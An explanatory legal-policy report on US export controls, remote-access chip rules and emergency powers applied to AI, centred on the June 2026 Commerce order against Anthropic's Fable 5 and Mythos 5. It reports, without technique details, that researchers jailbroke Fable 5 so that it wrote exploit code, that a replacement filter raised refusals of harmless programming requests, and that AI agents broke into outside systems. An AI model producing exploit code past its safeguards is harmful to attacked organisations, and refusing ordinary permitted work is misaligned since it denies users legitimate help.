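The Diffusion Rule also put model weights on the control list for the first time. The new entry covered closed-weight models trained with more than 10^26 operations, the same threshold as in Biden's reporting rule, and BIS could adjust it. Companies based in allied countries could receive the weights without a licence, and could store them in a capped country if the facility met specified security requirements.

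The control also applied to some models that no American company had trained. BIS wrote a second foreign-product rule that treated a data centre full of controlled chips as a factory and the weights as its product. A developer in Brazil that trained a closed model above the threshold on Nvidia chips could have needed American permission to send its own model to another country. Fine-tuning the model (training it further for a particular purpose) did not remove the control.

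Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access* (2025) describes the rule as targeting both frontier models and the computing power to create them. But companies that kept their weights private already had a commercial reason to protect them from theft, so the rule mostly added legal force to what they already wanted to do. It could still have changed where they ran their models, because moving a copy to a cheaper data centre abroad might have required a licence.

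### Objections and withdrawal

Chip companies objected to the limits on their sales, and allied governments to their place in the tiers. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were on the list of eighteen allies, so Poland and Portugal, both NATO members, faced the same caps as countries with no defence ties to the United States. Commerce withdrew the rule in May 2025 amid protests from both groups, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Its announcement said the rule "stifled American innovation" (Harvard Law Review, *Is Access to Fable an Export?*) and would have damaged relations with dozens of countries.

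The diplomatic objection was strong. The rule restricted about 120 countries to stop chips from reaching China through a few of them, and a friendly government that could not buy enough American chips had a reason to look for other suppliers. But dropping the caps did not address resale or Chinese companies renting chips abroad.

The earlier licence requirements remained in place pending a replacement for the Diffusion Rule, but Morrison Foerster reports that companies were unsure which parts of the rule were still valid, because some parts had written older BIS guidance into the regulations. In January 2026, BIS began reviewing some chip sales to China case by case instead of presuming it would refuse them, so the government was loosening one control while considering how to tighten another.

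### The November 2026 chip rule

The replacement came on 16 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote and directed the rule, a striking statement from the agency in charge of export controls.

BIS had previously classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations, so the new rule attaches the licence requirement to the chips instead. An exporter needs a licence if it knows that advanced chips are going to a data centre, in any country, that provides more than 12 million TPP to companies based in Macau or in countries under a US arms embargo, such as China, or to those companies' subsidiaries.

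That threshold equals about 750 H100s. Even at their theoretical maximum speed, 750 H100s would take more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. A Chinese company can therefore still rent enough chips for ordinary research but not for a frontier training run. Connected data centres that pool their computing power count as one. A company could perhaps rent 700 chips from each of several unconnected operators, but it would struggle to train a single large model across them.

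The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the text of the rule itself, and law firms' summaries of it set out the other main terms:

- **Customer checks.** The exporter must obtain information about the data centre's customers and who owns them. If the data centre refuses, BIS presumes that the exporter knew of the prohibited use.
- **Indirect use.** The rule also covers a customer from another country that trains models for a Chinese company.
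- **Later changes.** A data centre that already has the chips needs permission if it starts renting them to such companies above the threshold. Centres that were doing so before the rule came out have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence.
- **New destinations.** Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences for the chips themselves, because BIS sees a high risk of resale. American-owned buyers are exempt if the exporter files monthly reports. Holland & Knight adds the United Arab Emirates, with an exception for preapproved companies.
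- **Exception.** Systems that only recommend products or content, such as those of online shops, do not count.

BIS reviews licence applications case by case, and it can also impose the data-centre requirement on a particular company by sending an is-informed letter. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) says the rule is new in extending chip controls beyond physical shipment. In the House Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026), the committee's Republican chairman, John Moolenaar, welcomed the rule for closing loopholes that China had exploited "for years".

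The most contentious part is BIS's claim that its older controls had always covered not only direct sales to Chinese companies but also chips in a foreign data centre if a Chinese company remotely used more than half its computing power. BIS said companies that had read the rule differently should report themselves. Morrison Foerster calls these claims "contestable", and BIS's earlier position on cloud computing gives the companies a good argument. But an operator that disagrees has to risk a penalty to test BIS's reading.

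The rule abolished the Diffusion Rule's tiers, caps and control on weights. It kept the worldwide reach over foreign-made chips. The new restrictions on data centres abroad would be hard to enforce without that reach.

### Published weights and free speech

BIS could put closed weights back on the control list with another interim rule. The Institute for Law & AI thinks the government can usually restrict private, proprietary software much as it restricts physical goods, without raising free speech problems under the First Amendment. Restricting publication raises harder First Amendment questions.

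The exclusion for "published" software and data, which helped keep open-weight models out of the Diffusion Rule, generally covers whatever is available to the public without restrictions on passing it on. A developer that posts its weights for anyone to download has published them, whereas emailing them to a customer abroad is an export. The exclusion also protects university research and open-source software. BIS could try to narrow it because it is part of the agency's own regulations, and a developer could then sue.

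The developer would point to the encryption cases of the 1990s, when the government required a licence to publish strong encryption software online. The Institute notes that courts struck down such rules as prior restraints, which are bans imposed before anyone has spoken. In the best-known case, the mathematician Daniel Bernstein wanted to publish an encryption program's source code, the human-readable instructions that a programmer writes. A federal appeals panel sided with him in 1999 because cryptographers use source code to explain ideas to each other. The full court withdrew that opinion to rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before it did so. Another appeals court held in 2000 that source code is protected speech, but that the government has more room to regulate it because it also makes a computer do things. These rulings help a developer, but they do not settle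 whether the government may restrict weights.

The Institute suggests that the government's case may be stronger for weights than for source code, because weights "cannot be read or interpreted by humans". This fits the reasoning in Bernstein's case, since people don't use weights to explain ideas to each other, and the panel expressly said that it was not treating all software as speech.

The First Amendment can protect things that people cannot read. Nobody can read a music file, for example, but a law requiring a licence to publish one would clearly raise a free-speech problem. Researchers also study weights to learn how models work, and some publish them so that others can check their results. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would also have to argue that weights communicate nothing for the purposes of the First Amendment, even though it listed them as "technology", a category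 that export regulations use for information. The government could reply that companies need licences to export blueprints, which are also information, but those licences apply to private blueprints rather than published ones.

Even if weights get less protection, the government would still have to show that a restriction serves an important interest without limiting much more speech than necessary. That would be easier if the restriction covered a model that tests had shown could help someone make a biological weapon than if it covered every model above a compute threshold. It would be harder if people could already download a similar model from a foreign developer. A ban would also be useful only before publication, when courts are most distrustful of bans.

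BIS may also be able to use its rules on what Americans do. American people and companies need a licence to "support" certain weapons programs, and support includes any service they know may assist those programs. Some lawyers argue that giving access to a model could sometimes count as support, which would let BIS act without restricting the software itself. This approach works best against a developer that knowingly helps a particular weapons program, and less well against one that publishes its weights for everyone, because that developer may not know who will download them.

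## The June 2026 export order on two Anthropic models and the testing regime around it

In June 2026 the Commerce Department used export controls to cut off access to two Anthropic models that people were already using. The chip rules and the Diffusion Rule's control on model weights covered things a company sends from one place to another, but in this case nothing had moved, because Anthropic sold access to the models through servers. Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, writes that the government had never before enforced export controls against access to a model. The controls lasted 18 days and no court ruled on them, but officials have since threatened to use the same power against AI companies that do not cooperate with nominally voluntary oversight.

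### A voluntary framework, then a letter

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026). It gave agencies 60 days to set up a testing system for models with advanced hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), which handles electronic spying and code-breaking, would use classified tests to decide which models counted as "covered frontier models". A developer could then choose to give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners, and could work with officials to select those partners.

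The order also states that nothing in its section on testing authorizes a mandatory licence or preclearance for new models. This statement applies only to that section, and a later clause preserves the powers agencies already have under other laws, including the power to impose export controls.

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5, which share one underlying model, a week later, on 9 June. Fable 5 was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse in cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners in Project Glasswing, a defensive cybersecurity program.

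At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received an is-informed letter, the same kind of single-company licence notice that BIS sent Nvidia in 2022. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick signed the letter, which required a licence before any foreign national anywhere could access either model. The requirement covered Anthropic's own foreign employees in the United States. The law firm HSF Kramer (2026) says Commerce gave the company 90 minutes to act.

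The letter did not restrict Americans, but Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for every customer. It announced this that evening in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Its other models stayed available.

Lutnick eased the restriction in a second letter on 26 June. He exempted a list of trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees, but only for Mythos 5, so Fable 5, the more heavily guarded model, remained unavailable. Commerce lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

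In a letter described by DW, citing Reuters, Lutnick tied the lifting of the export order to a set of promises, including one to look for and deal with security problems proactively. *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) lists Anthropic's commitments to the government. The company would give officials early access to its most capable models and their safeguards, tell them quickly about significant ways around those safeguards, supply staff and computing power for joint research, and work towards a common industry standard. Some of this continued cooperation begun nearly two years earlier, and much of the rest resembles what the 2 June order had invited developers to do voluntarily.

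### What set it off

By all accounts, the affair began when researchers at Amazon, a large investor in Anthropic and a supplier of its computing power, found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards (a "jailbreak"). The model then identified several software vulnerabilities and wrote code showing how an attacker could exploit one of them. Reddie (2026) reports in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, passed the finding to officials.

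The two sides disagree about almost everything after that. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser whose account Rozenshtein relays, says that officials asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or withdraw the model and that the company refused. He says the flaw could have helped someone get a cyber weapon working, and that officials issued the export order reluctantly, as a last resort. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* relays an Axios report in which an official also said the administration had tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release. A senior official quoted in Lawrence (2026), *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*, blamed the company's attitude.

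Anthropic said it had seen only verbal evidence and that the vulnerabilities were minor and already known. It later reported that weaker models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could find the same vulnerabilities, and that every model it tested could write the same demonstration code. Anthropic ran these tests itself, but anyone with access to the models and the Amazon report could repeat them. It still trained a new filter, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, though the filter also causes more refusals of harmless programming requests.

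The government may also have had another motive for the order. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) mentions a single-source report that officials feared a China-linked group had gained access to Mythos. Anthropic says the government never raised this concern.

Hoefer thinks an unstated choice between two standards underlies the argument over the jailbreak. Under the first, a government could restrict a model only if it adds to what an adversary can already do with other tools. Anthropic's defense assumes this standard, and if its test results are right, the order did not meet it. Under the second, a government could restrict any model that has a dangerous ability, regardless of what else is available. The argument for this broader standard is that nobody can take an ability back once it has spread, so waiting for proof may mean acting too late. The broader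 standard would also cover nearly every frontier model, and an agency with few experts would find it easier to apply because it would not have to know what every rival model can do. Commerce never published which standard it was using.

### Emerging technology and military intelligence

Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, so lawyers could see which provisions Commerce had relied on. One was section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act, which lets Commerce put interim controls on emerging or foundational technologies essential to national security. The provision suits an emergency well, and it expressly allows Commerce to impose an interim control by telling a company that it needs a licence.

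The difficulty is what counts as an emerging technology. Section 4817 requires the executive to identify these technologies through an interagency process with a public comment period. Anthropic had released the models only three days before the letter, so the public cannot have commented on them. Commerce could answer that the technology was advanced AI in general, but then it would be hard to explain why the letter went to a single company. Rozenshtein reports that the government apparently had no plans to put similar controls on other models with comparable hacking abilities.

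It is also unclear whether a model is "technology" in the legal sense. The Act defines technology as information necessary to develop, produce or use some other item. Blueprints for a missile part qualify because they help someone make the part. Mayer Brown observes that Commerce did not name any item for which Fable 5 or Mythos 5 was necessary. Commerce had previously put weights on the control list, in the Diffusion Rule, but never a model as such. The regulations' definition of technology includes the word "models", but that wording dates from 1996 or earlier, when it could hardly have meant anything like Fable 5.

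Commerce also cited rule 744.22, which lets BIS require a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that it will reach the military-intelligence services of certain countries, including China, Russia and Venezuela. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave BIS a factual basis for seeing such a risk. But Commerce applied the requirement to all foreign nationals, including companies incorporated abroad and people who are neither US citizens nor lawful residents, so a French hospital needed a licence just as a Chinese spy agency did. Harvard Law Review points out that Commerce also did not explain which military-intelligence uses the models would serve.

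The order's breadth has a practical defense, since a Chinese intelligence officer can open an account from Paris under a false name and Anthropic could not check. But that is an argument for making the company verify its customers, or for blocking it from selling in risky places until it does. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* (2026), written before the letter became public, describes is-informed letters as a familiar tool that Commerce normally uses for dealings with specific customers, and calls this one's breadth unprecedented.

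The letter was also too narrow for the danger officials described. A jailbreak works as well for a criminal in the United States as for one abroad, but export law gave Commerce no power over Americans using a model at home. If Anthropic had been able to sort its users by nationality, it could have kept selling Fable 5 to American citizens without fixing anything. The IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, thinks the focus on foreigners was probably "an artifact of the only legal tool immediately available" and doubts that the administration meant to cut Europe off.

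### Whether answering a prompt is an export

Both provisions apply only to exports. Commerce therefore had to treat a foreign user as receiving an export when they get answers from a model that stays on American servers. The chatbot's reply does cross the border, but the user never receives the model's weights, design or source code, and a deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code.

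BIS's past guidance weighs against Commerce here. In advisory opinions of 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau said that letting someone use software remotely, without giving them its code or underlying technology, is not an export. Mayer Brown reports that companies have relied widely on these opinions and that the BIS website still carried them in June 2026. BIS also explained in a 2016 rule that a release requires the technology itself to be revealed, so briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and "theoretical or potential access" to technology is not one.

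Commerce could reply that an AI model's answers reveal something about the model itself. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the replies, which then gains some of the strong model's abilities. Anthropic has complained that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek do this. Because it calls distillation a serious leak, Anthropic cannot easily claim that its models' answers reveal nothing.

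Harvard Law Review responds, by analogy with ordinary software, that the possibility of distillation should not turn a chat into a release. Programmers convert their source code into object code, which only the computer needs to read. The regulations exclude object code from the deemed-export rule, even though a skilled engineer can work backwards from it, slowly and imperfectly, to something like the source code.

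Distillation is not exactly comparable to reverse engineering. It may well be easier, and developers have done it on a large scale, but it recovers less, because the copier ends up with a different model and never learns the original weights. Even if distillation did count as a release, it would take a great many answers. That might justify limits on heavy users or on accounts linked to rival developers, but it would not explain why a lawyer in Toronto needed a licence to ask one question.

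Rozenshtein suggests a better theory for the government, that a particular answer might count as technology if it contained information necessary to develop or use a controlled item, such as certain software for cyberattacks. This would avoid the problem of release, because the user does receive the answer. But the letter named the two models rather than a kind of answer, and most of what Fable 5 produced had nothing to do with hacking. To block everything, Commerce would have to show that Anthropic's filters were too weak to separate dangerous answers from harmless ones, which the two sides disputed.

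Commerce had a much stronger legal case for restricting foreign employees who could handle the weights. Rozenshtein calls the weights the "cleanest fit" for export controls, and Harvard Law Review agrees that giving someone access to them is probably a release. But using the rule this way has a serious drawback, because it could have locked out some of the researchers Anthropic needed to repair the safeguards. Lutnick's second letter exempted them after two weeks. According to Reddie, that letter expressly mentioned deemed exports, so Commerce had not given up its reading of the law when it loosened the order.

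Three days after the order, before the letter was public, Rozenshtein called the government's legal authority plausible. That authority looks weaker now that the letter has been published. Commerce could probably have defended an order limited to model weights, and perhaps one limited to certain kinds of answers, but not a ban on all use by foreigners.

### The bill that would cover remote access

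In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would amend the export-control statute to let BIS regulate remote access to controlled items. The bill had not become law when Commerce sent its letter, and Mayer Brown still described it as pending on 30 June. Both Rozenshtein and Mayer Brown read the bill as a sign that legislators thought BIS lacked this power.

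On its own, the bill is weak evidence. Members of one chamber in 2026 cannot settle what Congress meant when it passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018, and legislators sometimes write bills to remove doubt about a power an agency already has. But the bill is consistent with the advisory opinions, which BIS had all issued before 2018. Congress knew, or could easily have known, how the bureau treated cloud services, and did not change it.

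BIS's November 2026 rule supports the same conclusion, because it controls shipments of chips but not remote access to them. ChinaTalk's *BIS (Finally) Takes a Stand* discusses why this gap might lead Chinese companies to move from data centers in Malaysia to data centers near Washington, where the chips never leave the United States. If BIS could treat remote access as an export in its own right, it could easily have closed the gap.

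### The Legion lawsuit

Anthropic did not sue over the export order, although it was already fighting the administration in court over the Pentagon's decision to label it a supply-chain risk. Fortune (2026) notes that open hostility with the administration could interfere with the company's stock-market listing, for which it had recently filed papers after investors valued it at $965 billion. On 23 June, Anthropic publicly thanked officials for their "ongoing partnership".

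A customer challenged the order in court. Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting and case-management software for lawyers, sued in federal court in Washington on 23 June, according to NDTV's *Legal Tech Firm Sues US Over Order Limiting Foreign Access*. Its programmers in Canada had immediately lost access to the models. The company called the harm "immediate, irreparable, and existential" because rivals would pull ahead while it waited. It asked the judge to cancel the order and said it would seek an emergency halt in the meantime.

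Legion argued that Commerce had exceeded its powers under the statute. According to Harvard Law Review, it also argued that the models and their answers are "informational materials", which Congress has exempted from some economic restrictions. That exemption comes from IEEPA, the emergency economic statute, but Commerce had acted under a different law.

The court never ruled on any of this. Commerce lifted the controls a week after the complaint, and Legion dropped its claims (Sawicki, *Legal Tech Co. Drops Suit After Anthropic Embargo Is Lifted*, 7 July 2026). Commerce's reading of "export" therefore remains untested. Commerce can use it again, and another short order may also end before a judge can rule.

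### Voluntary measures backed by a threat

OpenAI felt the effect within two weeks. On 26 June, the day Lutnick partly exempted Mythos 5, OpenAI began a limited preview of its next model, GPT-5.6. It had shown the government the model's abilities beforehand, and at the government's request it released the model first to a small group of partners and told officials who they were. The company called this a short-term step and said in a blog post quoted in Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that such a process should not "become the long-term default", because it kept the best tools from users.

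There is no evidence that officials threatened OpenAI with a similar letter. The company wanted the testing framework to succeed, and its staff may have thought a staged release sensible for a model with strong hacking abilities. But they knew Commerce had just taken a competitor's best model off the market on a few hours' notice. Axios reported that both companies disliked the case-by-case approach and were pressing the administration to put the process in writing.

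The executive order's deadline for designing that process was 1 August. In mid-October the administration had still not published the framework, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026), which describes it as a de facto licensing system. Conner lists questions that an outsider could not answer, including which models the framework covers, who may read it and whether a developer that joins can still share its models with foreign governments. The last question matters to Anthropic, for example, because it had Britain's AI Security Institute test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch.

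In the White House Accord on Super Intelligence of 29 September, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which owns the AI developer xAI, promised internal controls and outside auditors. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The accord is not legally enforceable. In October the Super Intelligence Force, a group of officials from several agencies, told companies to report incidents, also without relying on a statute with penalties.

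Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the Force's vice chair, then supplied the missing penalty. In an interview for The Information's *Pentagon’s Emil Michael Vows Export Controls if AI Labs Don’t Cooperate*, he promised to use a range of executive tools, including export controls, to rein in companies that did not cooperate with the government. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reported on the interview on 19 October and added that Michael had ruled out Anthropic's return to Pentagon work. Michael did not define cooperation, so a company that misses a deadline under the accord, though it has broken no law, cannot know whether an official will see the delay as a refusal to cooperate.

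Those deadlines arrived on 3 December, when officials met the signatories. According to the White House statement, which CNA reproduces in part, the companies agreed to form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety by 31 December. By 31 January 2027, they would have minimum standards for internal controls and would "aim" to have an independent committee of each board review compliance. This sequence is a little odd, since auditors could start work a month before the standards they are supposed to check are in place. Folha de Pernambuco's *EUA* (2026) adds that the companies will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, and that the controls will cover biological as well as cyber risks.

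The promises are modest, and most of the companies probably have some of these controls already. A safety advocate could reasonably see the affair as a success because a single letter helped persuade the leading American developers to accept outside auditors within six months. But the companies were also under public pressure after AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems that summer, and several of their leaders were calling for oversight themselves. It is impossible to say how much Commerce's letter contributed.

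### The charge of unlawful pressure

The Cato Institute suggests that Michael's statement may be "jawboning", in which officials threaten punishment to get what they have not ordered by law. The Supreme Court set out its current rule on this in *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024). Officials may criticize and persuade as forcefully as they like, but they may not coerce a private party in order to punish or suppress speech they dislike. The gun-rights group claimed that Maria Vullo, who ran New York's financial regulator, had pressed insurers to stop doing business with it and offered to overlook their other violations if they did. The justices unanimously let the lawsuit proceed.

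A plaintiff therefore has to show both a threat and a purpose. To decide whether there was a threat, the Court considered the official's words and tone, the official's power over the target, whether the target took the words as a threat, and whether the official mentioned consequences. All four factors would weigh against Michael's statement. He named the consequence, Commerce had used it four months earlier, and the companies have good reason to take him seriously. The government could point out that Commerce, not Michael, sends the letters, but he helps lead a task force that the president set up to deal with these companies.

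The purpose at issue in *Vullo*, punishing or suppressing speech, is much harder to prove, because officials have mostly asked for testing, incident reports and delayed releases. Cato argues that developing and using AI involves a great deal of protected expression, and it worries that an administration could use the same tools against a company it considers "too woke". That would be close to *Vullo*, but an order to fix a security flaw would not be unless the flaw was a pretext.

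In Anthropic's case, there is some evidence of pretext. The company had publicly refused the Pentagon's terms, and its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called for tighter regulation days before the letter. Rozenshtein reports that Defense Secretary Hegseth celebrated the order as proof that he had been right to throw the company out. In August a federal judge ruled that the Pentagon's blacklisting had violated Anthropic's constitutional rights (Axios, *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026), but that ruling concerned another department's decision and does not show why Commerce acted. There is also evidence against pretext. A company with a large stake in Anthropic had made a real security report, Commerce lifted the order once Anthropic had improved its filter, and officials asked OpenAI to hold back its model too. A *Vullo* claim against the export order would be arguable,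 but one against the whole testing regime would probably fail on the evidence so far.

Officials' main defense is that nothing else was fast enough. They say that Anthropic had declined their request to act, the voluntary framework was ten days old and not yet in practice, and hackers would not wait for a rulemaking. Congress had passed no law that covered the problem. In The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*, Michael warned in November that without a clear framework "535 legislators" might produce a rule that killed the industry, and he promised a public list of the laws that already apply.

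Officials had a good case for acting quickly on 12 June if they sincerely believed what Sacks described. Their case would be stronger if they had tried something narrower than a worldwide ban. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) argues for options between inaction and a shutdown. The second letter shows that Commerce could write such an option, since the letter let selected organizations keep working with Mythos 5.

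The need to act quickly does not justify keeping the rules secret for months afterwards. On the night of the shutdown, Anthropic asked for a statutory process "grounded in technical facts", and Amodei had written that month that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, with protection against political favoritism. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation already tests frontier models before release, as Hoefer points out, but the government has not published a standard for which results lead to which restrictions. Officials could publish one and still send a company a letter the same evening it failed. But they would have to apply the standard to every developer, including those on good terms with the White House.

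## Emergency economic powers and supply-chain rules against foreign AI services

Export controls cover what leaves the United States, so they do little to stop Americans from using a foreign AI service at home. To restrict that use, a president would probably turn to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) or to the supply-chain rules the Commerce Department has issued under it. No administration has yet used either to ban a foreign AI model. Trump did use IEEPA against the Chinese-owned video app TikTok in 2020, and the court rulings that stopped him are the closest thing to a precedent.

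### How IEEPA works

To use IEEPA, a president first declares a national emergency over an "unusual and extraordinary" threat that comes at least substantially from abroad. The president or a delegated agency then identifies transactions or property that fall under US jurisdiction and in which a foreign country or national has "any interest". The government can investigate, regulate or prohibit those transactions. The statute also lists other verbs, including "block" and "compel", but the Supreme Court ruled in 2026 that none of the statute's verbs lets a president impose tariffs.

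IEEPA's "any interest" requirement is easy to meet. An American who pays a Chinese developer for a chatbot subscription meets it, as does an American developer that sells access to a bank in Paris. An American company selling its own model to an American customer normally does not, so IEEPA can't serve as a general AI safety law. The Institute for Law & AI suggests it could support a partial licensing system, in which foreign companies would have to follow safety rules to sell in the United States, or American developers would have to pass an evaluation before selling abroad. Harvard Law Review points out that Treasury's sanctions on Russia already restrict some cloud services.

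The president can't use IEEPA to regulate two kinds of exchange "directly or indirectly". The original 1977 law excluded personal communications that do not involve a transfer of anything of value. In 1988 Congress also excluded the import and export of "informational materials", after officials had seized books and magazines from countries under embargo. In 1994 it extended that exception to any "format or medium of transmission" and added compact discs and CD-ROMs to the listed examples. Courts decided the TikTok cases on the basis of these two exceptions.

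### The TikTok orders of 2020

In May 2019 Trump declared an emergency over technology from companies that foreign adversaries control. On 6 August 2020 he relied on it to act against TikTok, which had more than 100 million American users and belonged to ByteDance, a Beijing company. Officials justified this by saying that China could obtain the users' data and use the app to spread propaganda. On 14 August Trump separately ordered ByteDance to sell the American business, using the government's power to review foreign investments.

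Commerce then published five prohibitions, none of which applied to users. App stores could not distribute or update TikTok after 27 September. From 12 November, other companies could not host the app, speed up its delivery, carry its traffic under direct contract or build its code into their own products. TikTok would have stopped working properly even for people who already had it.

TikTok sued in Washington, where the government argued that it was regulating deals between businesses, not speech. Judge Carl Nichols rejected this argument on 27 September, hours before the app-store ban was due to start. He wrote that the purpose and effect of the prohibitions was to reduce the number of American users "to zero", according to Treasury & Risk's *In 11th Hour, Why a DC Judge Sided With TikTok Against Trump* (2020). On 30 October, Judge Wendy Beetlestone in Philadelphia blocked all five prohibitions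 in a suit by three people who earned money from their TikTok videos, and Nichols did the same on 7 December. A court had also halted similar prohibitions on the Chinese messaging app WeChat, as the law firm O'Melveny's *Preliminary Injunctions Delay Implementation of Commerce Department Orders Targeting TikTok and WeChat* describes.

Both judges thought the government was probably regulating information "indirectly", but they disagreed about what that word means. In *TikTok Inc. v. Trump* (2020), Judge Nichols of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia looked to the government's stated goals. He reasoned that closing the New York Times might be lawful if it were smuggling drugs, since any loss of news would be a side effect. Closing it to stop the news would be unlawful, even if officials did so by forbidding anyone to sell it ink. In TikTok's case, officials had written that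 they wanted to stop users' text, images and video from reaching China and propaganda from reaching Americans, so information was their target.

In *Marland v. Trump* (2020), Judge Beetlestone of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania reasoned that the government's goals did not matter. Congress had added "indirectly" to the statute in 1988, she wrote, because officials kept excusing such restrictions as side effects of trade measures. Shutting a platform that 100 million Americans used to exchange videos had an obvious effect on information, and she considered that effect sufficient.

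Nichols also faulted Commerce for ignoring divestiture as an obvious alternative. The department had written in its own memorandum that the danger would remain "barring a complete divestiture", yet the ban would have taken effect even if ByteDance had sold.

These were preliminary rulings about who was likely to win, and no appeals court reviewed them. Biden withdrew the TikTok and WeChat orders in June 2021 and told Commerce to examine foreign-linked apps through its supply-chain process instead.

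### Weights, prompts and answers

No court has decided how the two exceptions apply to AI. The Institute for Law & AI considers the status of model weights uncertain. According to Harvard Law Review, Anthropic's Fable 5 and its answers are both arguably informational materials. The TikTok rulings suggest that courts could treat weights, prompts and answers differently from one another.

A prompt to DeepSeek's app is text that someone in America sends to a Chinese company. Nichols treated the text and images that TikTok users shared as informational materials, so a ban meant to keep prompts out of China would closely resemble the one he blocked. The personal-communications exception fits chatbots less well. Nichols held that it depends on whether the people communicating exchange anything of value, regardless of whether the platform profits from carrying their messages. But a chatbot company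 is itself a party to the conversation, and its subscribers pay it.

A chatbot's answers are harder to classify. Beetlestone discussed an earlier appeals ruling, *United States v. Amirnazmi*, which distinguished mass-produced material, which the president cannot restrict, from material made to one buyer's specifications, which he can. A chatbot writes each answer in response to one user's question, so the government could call the answers custom-made. DeepSeek's lawyers could reply that Beetlestone cared less about when or how each video was made than about whether the ban would cut off a wide exchange of information, which blocking a popular chatbot might also do.

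By the same test, published weights have a better claim to protection than the answers they produce, because the developer finishes one set of files and gives everyone an identical copy, much as a publisher does with a CD-ROM. But according to a 1994 congressional report, the exception was meant for information that the First Amendment protects, so the outcome could depend on whether weights are speech, an unsettled question that also arises under export controls. Closed weights sent to a single foreign customer are easier to restrict because they look less like a publication and because the exception leaves out some exports already controlled on national-security grounds.

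The reason officials give for a ban could also matter. They might do better under Nichols's approach by citing hidden malware than by citing propaganda or the flow of users' text, but changing the reason would help very little under Beetlestone's.

### What the 2024 statute added

In April 2024 Congress passed a law that gave ByteDance until 19 January 2025 to sell TikTok. If it didn't, app stores and hosting companies would have to drop the app or face fines of up to $5,000 for each American user. TikTok had 170 million American users, so the theoretical maximum fine was $850 billion.

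The law used much the same mechanism that Commerce had tried in 2020, but Congress did not have to respect IEEPA's exceptions, since they limit only the powers that IEEPA gives the president. The law also let TikTok avoid the ban through a sale, the alternative that Nichols had criticised Commerce for overlooking. On 17 January 2025 the Supreme Court upheld the law without dissent against a First Amendment challenge. The justices assumed that the law burdened speech, but found that preventing China from collecting data on 170 million Americans justified it, without needing to rely on the fear of propaganda. They stressed that TikTok's size and the control China could exert over it made the case unusual, and that a law aimed at someone else would need its own analysis.

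Unlike the emergency orders, the statute survived in court, but its enforcement still depended on the president. TikTok went dark briefly in January 2025. On his first day back in office, Trump told the Justice Department not to enforce the law while he looked for a buyer, and he extended the delay several times. The sale to a group led by the software company Oracle and the investment firm Silver Lake closed in January 2026, a year after the deadline, according to The Straits Times' *White House lifts curbs on TikTok use on US government devices*. In August the White House allowed TikTok back on federal devices, after the Justice Department concluded that the new company operated independently of ByteDance.

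It is debatable whether the sale removed the original danger. ByteDance kept 19.9%, just below the 20% at which the 2024 law treats an app as foreign-controlled. The Chinese state newspaper Global Times reports in *US lifts TikTok federal-device ban, highlighting platform’s enduring US appeal* that ByteDance's global TikTok business also still runs some American advertising and e-commerce. Masnick, Bode and Gellis point out in *Bytedance stories* that users never had to switch apps, which they take as proof that the fears were overblown. A less cynical reading is that the new owners changed who controls the data and the recommendation system, neither of which users would see. Either way, Congress forced a change of ownership, which the 2020 orders had failed to do.

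### The supply-chain process

The May 2019 emergency also supports a slower procedure under the information and communications technology and services (ICTS) rules. Commerce can review a product on its own initiative or after a referral from another agency. Officials assess whether a "foreign adversary", a category that includes China and Russia, owns, controls or has jurisdiction over the supplier, and whether the transaction poses an undue or unacceptable risk. After consulting other departments, Commerce issues an initial determination, which the company has 30 days to contest or answer with proposed safeguards. Commerce then consults again and makes a final determination to ban the transaction, allow it, or allow it with conditions. The process should take 180 days, but the secretary can extend it.

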